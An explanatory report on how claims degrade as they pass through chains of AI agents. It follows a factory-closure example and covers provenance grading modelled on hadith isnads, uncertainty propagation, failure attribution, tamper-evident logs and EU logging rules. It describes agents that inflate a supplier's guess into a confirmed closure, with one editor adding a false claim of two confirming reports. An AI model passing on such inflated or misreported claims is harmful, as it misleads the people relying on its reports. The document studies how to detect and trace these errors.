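Five agents handled the claim on any route through the factory chain, but only three steps put the claim of closure itself at risk. The report writers copied their sentence exactly, and the editor kept the claim of closure while adding a false claim that two reports confirmed it. So 65% is a better estimate of the probability than the 60% that comes from assuming a 10% error rate for each of the five agents.

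An editor who opened the newsletter would regain all the confidence lost to rewriting and return to 80%, but the supplier's own error would remain. The editor might also decide that 80% was too high, since "thinks" and "might" don't sound like someone who is right four times in five.

Even when every agent rewrites, a fixed rate of loss per handoff can fit badly. In Cao and Dou's chains with one model and no record, the first agent caused most of the loss. If every later agent had lost the same share of claims as the first, about 23% would have survived all five agents, instead of 63%. Perhaps the first agent had already changed the claims that were easiest to distort.

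Their figures also give a rough idea of how much a record helps. Without a record, 11.4% of outputs contradicted the original claim; with one, 1.6% did. If we assume that true and false claims are reversed at these same rates, and ignore all other damage, claims from a source that is right 80% of the time end up right 73% of the time without a record and 79% with one.

A handoff can even raise reliability, if the receiving agent corrects more claims than it gets wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 incoming claims are right, and the agent corrects 30% of the wrong ones but introduces errors into 5% of the right ones. It fixes six claims and spoils four, so 82 are right when it passes them on. An agent might manage this when the claims are textbook science, but not when they are a supplier's guesses.

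### What hadith scholars did about unreliable transmitters

Islamic scholars had to judge chains of testimony without error rates. Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. After he died in 632, these reports circulated through ever longer chains of people, some of whom forgot, misunderstood or invented things. Scholars recorded each report with its isnad, the full list of people who had passed it on, and kept biographical records of how reliable those people were. In July 2026 Raja turned their methods into a design for AI systems that gather claims into a shared knowledge base.

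Every claim carries a list of the sources, programs, model versions and people that produced or changed it. If a step is missing, the claim can't be graded above "weak", however reliable the recorded steps are. Each transmitter has a separate grade for each subject: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. A new version of a model starts without a grade. Raja prefers grades to decimals because unsupported precision can lead people to trust a number too much.

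The chain takes the grade of its worst transmitter, adjusted for the kind of step. Extracting or shortening a text can only lose information, so the lowest grade stands. A model that combines sources may repair an earlier error, so it can raise the grade, but only with corroboration and no higher than the model's own grade. Raja also thinks two passes through the same lossy step should count as worse than one. Taking the lowest grade doesn't capture this, and the published software doesn't yet lower the grade for repeated passes.

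Independent chains can raise a claim's grade up to a limit, as long as at least one of them meets a minimum standard. Hadith scholars watched for apparently separate chains that ran through the same person. Similarly, the software does not count chains that share a transmitter, a model family or an original source.

Finally, the system judges the content separately from the chain, because a reliable chain can carry a false claim. In a trial on physics textbooks, a prototype found 19 contradictions, such as one between the formulas for the momentum of a photon and of an ordinary moving object. Both formulas were correct in their own areas, so a reviewer needed to specify where each applied. All 19 were of this kind, so the trial didn't test whether the system could catch a plain error.

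The two judgements together determine what happens to the claim:

| Chain | Content agrees with what is known | Content contradicts it | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all transmitters reliable | Serve to the user | Send to a human reviewer | Serve with a caveat |
| Complete, at least one transmitter ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat and look for corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
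| Incomplete, or includes a weak transmitter | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Includes a rejected transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter |

The factory claim reached the editor without any mention of the newsletter or the supplier, so it would count as incomplete. With a full record, it would move up only one row, because nobody has graded the supplier. In both cases the system would have nothing to check the closure against, so it would hold the claim for a person to review.

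### Twenty thousand textbook claims

Raja tested the design on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, using 30% of them to grade the transmitters and the rest to evaluate the system. The transmitters were a simulated text extractor and a simulated language model. Software corrupted a set share of the claims each one handled, for instance by swapping digits or dropping a "not". The test therefore covers known, artificial faults, not the errors models make when they rewrite.

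The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chain included a rejected transmitter, 29% of all claims in the evaluation. This shows that the software applies its rule, but most of the quarantined claims were probably sound, because the rejected transmitter was designed to corrupt only 15% of its claims.

The system worked out suitable grades for three of the four transmitters from audits alone. It never graded the fourth, an old extractor with the highest fault rate, 18%. Raja says the old extractor handled too few of the claims used for grading, especially once these were divided by subject. This is a little puzzling, since Raja also describes assigning extractors to claims at random with equal chances. The missing grade matters because, under the table's rules, an ungraded transmitter gets better treatment than one known to be weak.

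The system served no corrupt claims, but it served very few claims overall. It never served more than 4.8% of the total, even as the share that the simulated human reviewer could handle ranged from 5% to 50%. Raja blames the content check, which mostly compared words and returned "can't tell" for most real prose. In a separate analysis, a looser rule for lowering grades raised the share served to 10%, but at the loosest settings the system recovered none of the four grades.

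This ceiling left the main comparison inconclusive. Raja had planned to compare the isnad system's error rate with a simpler system's at equal coverage, starting at 20% of claims. The simpler system had an error rate of 15.1% at that level, but the isnad system could not reach it. The simpler system was also a poor baseline, because it chose claims by a made-up confidence score that the software assigned before corrupting the claims. That score could not have detected the faults, so the experiment provides no evidence about models' real confidence.

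The textbooks overlapped too little to test corroboration in the same experiment, so Raja tested it separately. The software raised the grade in all 603 evaluated cases from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and in all 104 cases from two physics textbooks by different authors. It also correctly did not raise the grade in eight Wikipedia cases designed to fail. Raja ran no such cases on the textbooks.

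The Wikipedia result is less reassuring than it looks because, as Raja acknowledges, Simple English articles are often simplified versions of the English ones. Some of the 603 upgrades may therefore be based on counting an article and its own summary as two sources, which was the factory editor's mistake.

### Can agents pass a number instead?

An agent could also attach a probability to its claim and let the next agent update it. For this to help, the probabilities should be well calibrated, so that 65% of the claims labelled 65% are true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that calibration alone isn't enough. If 65% of all claims are true, labelling every claim 65% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help to tell the true ones from the false ones. The paper describes language models' calibration as "mixed".

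Most research on passing uncertainty between agents measures the AUROC rather than calibration. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well the scores rank answers, so halving every risk score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

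Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, combine an agent's own risk of error with the risk it inherits. For an agent with one sender, the rule is:

*risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − acceptance × sender's risk)*

Acceptance is the agent's own rating, from 0 to 1, of how much it relied on the sender. Each extra sender adds another bracket of the same form. In one example, three agents work out how many hours each of four painters spent on a house. Two wrongly divide the total by four, and a summariser accepts their answer. The summariser rates its own risk at 0.10, and the rule raises this to 0.469.

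When an agent fully accepts a report from one sender, the rule reduces to multiplication, so it would give the factory claim 58%. The rule also assumes that errors from different senders are independent, and it treats each sender as another source of error. If the editor fully accepted both reports and had no risk of its own, the rule would put the closure at 34%. The result would be the same if the reports came from two unconnected suppliers, because the rule never raises confidence when reports agree. Treating the copies as independent witnesses had led to 78%, so a developer can set confidence too low or too high from the same two reports.

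The rule usually improves ranking. Liu and colleagues tested it on systems of four agents answering mathematics, medical and programming questions. For medical questions passed along a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, the rule raised the AUROC to 0.791, from 0.600 when using only the last agent's stated confidence. Most other settings improved less, and a few got worse.

Receivers' reports of how much they relied on the sender, called acceptance, were informative too. When a sender was wrong, receivers that reported the least reliance repeated the error 5% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97% of the time. Some of these receivers may have made the same mistake independently. Setting every acceptance to 1 lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the benefit came from including the sender's risk rather than from weighting it by acceptance.

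Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration and acknowledge that the acceptance scores may be poorly calibrated. The summariser's score of 0.469 is therefore a reason to check its answer, but it doesn't mean that 47% of such answers are wrong.

Under this rule, raising the sender's risk can never lower the receiver's. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) object that receivers sometimes correct a wrong message and sometimes overrule a right one. Their method learns two adjustments for each exchange, one for when the sender is right and one for when it is wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk.

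The method raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average over one that looked only at the receiver. In simple chains, the average rose from 0.631 to 0.655 when the method carried risk forward from earlier steps instead of using only the last sender's score. That supports tracking the whole chain, but at 0.655 many errors still look safer than correct answers. The method also needs past runs with known answers, and it can score an exchange only after the receiver has written its output. The purchasing manager could therefore use it to decide whether to distrust the analyst's report, but it would come too late to help the analyst decide how far to trust the extractor.

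A single number also leaves out the alternatives. If the editor receives "closure in March, 65%", the other 35% might mean a closure in June or no closure at all. News that the factory has taken orders for May would make a March closure less likely, but the editor couldn't tell whether to shift that probability to June or to no closure. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes on a list of possible answers, each with a weight and some of the model's internal data about it, and revises the weights as evidence arrives.

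They compared this method with four earlier ones on several kinds of question. These are the AUROCs for yes-or-no questions from a dataset called BoolQ:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 0.590 | 0.579 |
| TRACER | 0.508 | 0.473 |
| AUQ | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| UProp | 0.558 | 0.576 |
| LProp | 0.796 | 0.766 |

The results for AUQ, which stores an agent's confidence and explanations in its memory, show the risk of choosing a method based on tests with one model. AUQ was second best with Qwen, but with Mistral it ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones more often than not. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and task, but it relies on a model's internal data, which companies that rent a closed model usually can't see.

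The handoff tests again measured ranking and accuracy, not calibration. Shi, Zhang and colleagues did report Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, but only for the part of the system that rates a fixed answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does address calibration, but it uses confidence signals from a complete run to estimate whether the result is right, so it doesn't need to set a deduction for each handoff.

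The manufacturer could check its own chain much more simply. It could save every prediction that reaches the purchasing manager with a confidence of about 65%, wait until the predicted date has passed, and count how many came true. If only 40% did, the agents would need to lower their confidence more at each handoff, even if they ranked the predictions perfectly by likelihood.

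## Can a claim be traced back through the chain afterwards?

Suppose March passes and the factory is still open. The manufacturer has already moved its orders elsewhere, and the purchasing manager wants to know how a supplier's guess came to be reported as a confirmed closure. If the manufacturer saved what each agent received and wrote, an investigator can see which agents handled the claim. It is much harder to tell what evidence each sentence was based on and where the mistake happened.

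### Logs and lineages

A log lists events in the order they happened. For the factory chain, it might show that the extractor opened the newsletter at 9:00, the analyst received the extractor's records at 9:02, and the editor opened two reports at 9:10. A lineage links each claim in the final text back through every earlier version to its evidence.

Tracing is harder in practice than in the factory example, where each agent handles a single claim. A real analyst might read 30 records about a dozen suppliers before writing a page. The log would show that the record about the factory was one of the 30, but not whether "likely" came from that record, from another about falling orders, or from the model's training. It would also show that the editor opened two separate reports, but not that both trace back to the same summary, which a lineage would show.

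*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes nine kinds of link between the items in an agent's run. Four of them are enough to describe the analyst's step:

| Link | In the factory chain | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The analyst received the extractor's record | The software logs it |
| Derivation | "Likely closure" is a reworded "possible factory closure" | Compare the two texts |
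| Dependence | Without the record, the analyst would not have predicted a closure | Rerun the analyst without the record |
| Support | The record justifies calling the closure likely | Judge the content of both texts |

The log directly shows only that the analyst used the record. The analyst also reworded the record and depended on it, but the record didn't support "likely". A complete log could therefore show no sign of the error.

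The survey also classifies links by how they were recorded. The software may have logged the link, a person or model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it, for example by adding a citation. A declared link is the weakest, because an agent can cite a page it never used. An investigator who draws all the links on one diagram should label how each was recorded, because otherwise inferred links will look as reliable as logged ones.

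### From a wrong figure to a smooth sentence

Tracing usually starts when someone notices an error, and rewriting can make errors harder to notice. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and a writer describes this as "significant cost headwinds". A reviewer without the source documents approves the report because it is consistent.

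To measure the effect, they built a chain of four agents that answered 140 questions about company filings. A program planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims at each stage without seeing any sources, while a program compared the figures with reference data.

| Text checked | Errors GPT-4o flagged | Errors the program flagged | Errors either flagged |
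|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when figures became calculations and calculations became prose. The reviewer's editing made little difference.

Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final text. Some of these may have been missing from the text instead, since a checker can't flag a number that the writer left out. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained at the end of an unchecked chain.

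That experiment also tested a program that checked the text at every handoff against reference figures and told the next agent what to correct. The escape rate is the share of errors that a check missed. Singh and Pawar divided by all 346 planted errors each time, even though many had already gone by the later checks. The last column below divides by the errors still in the text:

| Handoff | Reported escape rate | Planted errors still in the text | Escape rate among those |
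|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | about 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | about 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | about 57% |

Errors still became harder to catch, but the reported 89.3% greatly overstates how many were beyond reach by the last handoff.

Singh and Pawar multiply the three reported rates and predict that 10.6% of errors would survive, but 16.2% did. They attribute the gap to reformatted numbers. Multiplying also assumes that the checks miss errors independently, and these mostly missed the same ones. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so about 94% of the errors that escaped the first also escaped the other two.

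A single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place, hardly better than no check. It was bound to do badly on this measure, because no agent came after it to make corrections. The experiment still gives a good reason to check figures before anyone calculates with them. It also suggests storing the inputs to each calculation, because an investigator who has only "8.3%" can't tell which of the two years' costs was wrong.

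### When nothing in the trace looks unusual

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) looked for signs of bad information in the logs. They took 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. A team of agents did each task with the file intact and again after the researchers damaged the material extracted from it, for example by swapping columns or blurring an image. This gave 614 pairs of runs across three models.

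The researchers reduced each run to a sequence of events, such as which agent acted and which tool it called, and ignored the wording. They then measured how far the two sequences differed:

*divergence = edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence*

If a clean run has three events and the damaged run has the same three plus six others, the divergence is 6/9, or 0.67. Repeated clean runs usually had a divergence of zero, so larger values mostly reflected the damage.

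| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no change in events | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Clear change in events | 40.3% | 39.9% |

Mazhar and colleagues call the 15.3% of runs silent semantic corruption. In one case, a watermark on an image left the sequence of agents and tools unchanged, but the final list of fractions was missing some entries. These runs used about as many tokens as clean ones, so an alarm for high token use or repeated attempts would have missed them. The 40.3% could set off false alarms, because the agents took a different route but still reached the original outcome.

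Laundering in the factory chain would also be silent. The six agents run in a fixed order, so changing "might" to "will" in the newsletter would change the final report but none of the events. An investigator could find the change by comparing the saved wording with that of a clean run, but a clean run is seldom available.

Even when the events differ, the first difference shows only where the damage became visible, not which item caused it. Mazhar and colleagues leave finding the cause to future research, and suggest working backwards through the recorded dependencies, then rerunning the task without each suspect item.

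### Which agent, and at which step?

Other research examines failed runs to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 systems. The paper's best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

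Results have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran the 2025 methods with newer models and compared them with their own:

| Method and model | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 result | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Read the whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Repeatedly halve the log, Qwen3.8-Max | Who&When | 64.1% | 37.5% |
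| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, text | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA first maps which earlier steps each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what later agents did with it, and picks the decisive one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, another compared two rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the comparison as the decisive step, because the table had contained the missing film.

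Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tested whether such a map is enough. Adding it to a plain reading of the log changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points on four sets of failures. They then added an audit of selected handoffs, which checked whether each agent had used its source faithfully, including whether it had treated uncertain information as fact. This raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. The gain is modest, but it fits the distinction between use and support, and the same check would work well for the analyst's "likely".

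The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created the benchmark's 12,326 failures by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. Each failure therefore has one clear cause. In BLADE's audits of one system's planted failures, 59.5% of the decisions flagged for a new error were the decisive step, compared with 11.9% on the naturally occurring failures in Who&When.

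Planted errors can also leave clues. Guo and colleagues found that one system's instruction ledger revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed the ledger before testing. A method that used the ledger could have scored well without analyzing the failure.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides a more realistic resource: 220 failed runs with their full traces, and systems that researchers can rerun. An investigator could test a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning the system.

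These methods work less well for laundering than for ordinary failures. They apply only to runs known to have failed, so they would miss a laundered claim that happened to be true. They also look for one decisive step, whereas the extractor, analyst, summariser and editor each made the claim look better founded. The purchasing manager would be helped more by a list of every step that strengthened the claim without new evidence than by the identification of a single step.

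### Recording the links during the run

An investigator has less to infer if the software records links while the agents work. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how data was produced. The standard links entities, such as files, to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or software responsible. PROV-AGENT adds prompts, responses, model calls and agents' decisions.

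A developer adds a line of code to each tool and wraps the connection to the model. The software saves each tool's inputs and outputs, along with the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings, and links them in a graph. A user can then trace bad data back to its origin or forward to everything it affected.

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, a researcher can retrieve the prompt and sensor data behind it, then find the later layers that depended on that decision. The preliminary evaluation used a mock version of the printer's workflow. It showed that such searches were possible but did not measure how often they found the real cause.

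If the supplier withdrew the guess, the manufacturer could search forwards to find every report that had used it, including ones the purchasing manager had never seen. But each item in the graph is a whole prompt or response, so if the analyst's response contained 40 claims about a dozen suppliers, the graph would link all 40 to the same inputs. A person or model would still have to match each claim to its evidence.

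### What a court would ask of the record

If the factory's owner sued, the manufacturer might offer its log as evidence. American law would first require the manufacturer to authenticate the log by giving enough evidence for a court to find that it is what the manufacturer says it is. For the analyst's entry, that could mean showing that the analyst produced this text on that date, which version of the model wrote it, and how the logging software worked. The federal rules sometimes accept a qualified person's written certification instead of live testimony about an electronic system.

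A chain of custody is an account of who held a piece of evidence between its collection and the hearing. It is meant to show that nobody swapped or altered the evidence. For a bag of suspected drugs, it would cover the officer who sealed the bag, the storeroom and the laboratory. For an agent's log, it would cover where the manufacturer stored the log, who could edit or delete entries, and who exported the copy for court. Courts often admit evidence despite gaps in the chain but give it less weight.

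Both questions are about the record, not the closure. Even a flawless record would be no evidence that the supplier was right.

ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* offers lawyers a set of practice arguments, one of which is that output without a recorded model version is unauthenticated. That is probably too strict as a rule, since other evidence might identify the output. It is still sensible advice for developers, because an investigator can't rerun the model that wrote "likely" without knowing which model it was.

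### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed. If the analyst's software had signed "Trade press points to a likely closure", the signature would prove to the editor that the message was signed with the analyst's key and had not been altered since.

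The signature would not prove that the factory was going to close or that the trade press had said so. If someone had stolen the key, it would not even prove that the analyst wrote the message. If every agent in the chain had signed its output, the supplier's guess would still have travelled just as far, and every mistaken message would have had a valid signature.

Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, would make signed records easier to exchange. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning, with times and links between entries. The first of its seven goals is to show that a recording matches the actual conversation. Signing the file isn't enough, because the software could omit a message before it signs, so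 the draft also provides for evidence about the system that made the recording. The draft was an early proposal, and this version expired on August 29, 2026.

The other proposal concerns "action capsules", which record an agent's actions, including those that failed or that the system blocked. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) proposes adding references to the permission for an action and to the source of the belief behind it. A capsule could then show that an agent had permission to cancel the factory's order but relied on material from an untrusted source when it did so.

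Rampalli, whose company may seek patents on extensions of the method, warns in the draft that "tamper-evidence is not honesty" and that a reference is not a proof until someone follows it and checks what it leads to.

A signature also doesn't stop the key's owner from rewriting an old record and signing it again. Capsules can make this harder if each record includes a digest of the one before it, like the code that Kadaboina's scheme computes from a web page, so that changing one record breaks the link to the next. The owner could still rebuild the whole series unless an outside service holds a copy of the latest digest. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no such protection in the published descriptions of the logging and provenance systems it reviewed.

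### Logging law in late 2026

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs, and Article 26(6) requires the organisations that use the systems to keep them for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. ComplexDiscovery reported that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. It also reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, entered its final ballot on August 28, 2026.

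The factory agents would probably fall outside Article 12 even after 2027, since monitoring suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. A system that ranks job applicants would be covered, but an employer could log every event in it and still be unable to show what evidence supported one sentence about an applicant. Birkholz and colleagues quote Article 12 as asking for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Article 12's most detailed requirements apply to biometric identification, and include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

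Even before these dates, a court could make the manufacturer produce whatever relevant logs it had if the factory's owner sued. The manufacturer could also face penalties for deleting them once it expected a lawsuit.

### How long to keep the log, and who should hold it

Six months may be too short. If the manufacturer cancelled its orders in January and the owner sued in October, a log kept for only the minimum period would have been deleted. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months, which matches the payment card industry's rule. American federal agencies must keep their logs longer, for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in an archive.

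Longer storage increases the risk to privacy. The log may contain the supplier's name, employees' messages and anything else the agents read. Replacing the name with a digest may not hide it. If the factory has 40 suppliers, anyone with the list can compute all 40 digests and see which one matches. Rampalli recommends adding a secret random value before computing the digest, or using a reference instead. Rampalli also warns that a provenance record can reveal which sources an agent has read.

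Tamper-proof storage also makes it harder to delete personal data. A practical compromise is to keep the supplier's name and the original text in a separate store, and only protected digests of them in the permanent record. The manufacturer could then delete the name without breaking the links between records, but nobody could use the log to find the supplier after that.

The manufacturer also has a stake in what the log shows, because its own agents introduced the errors. It may not hold all of the evidence, since the company that runs the model may store the prompts and responses under its own retention policy and delete them before the manufacturer asks for them. A contract can set in advance how long each company keeps its records and who can see them. An outside copy of the digests would help the factory's owner detect later changes to the log, but not entries that the manufacturer left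 out.

Decisions about what to record can matter as much as later tampering. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial points out that engineers may log only one request in a hundred, or store a digest of a prompt instead of its text, simply to save money. It also argues that a system with no field for uncertainty can't record any. The extractor's form had no such field, so an investigator who read only its output would honestly but wrongly report that the newsletter had named no doubtful source. The saved newsletter page would correct that mistake, if the manufacturer still had it.
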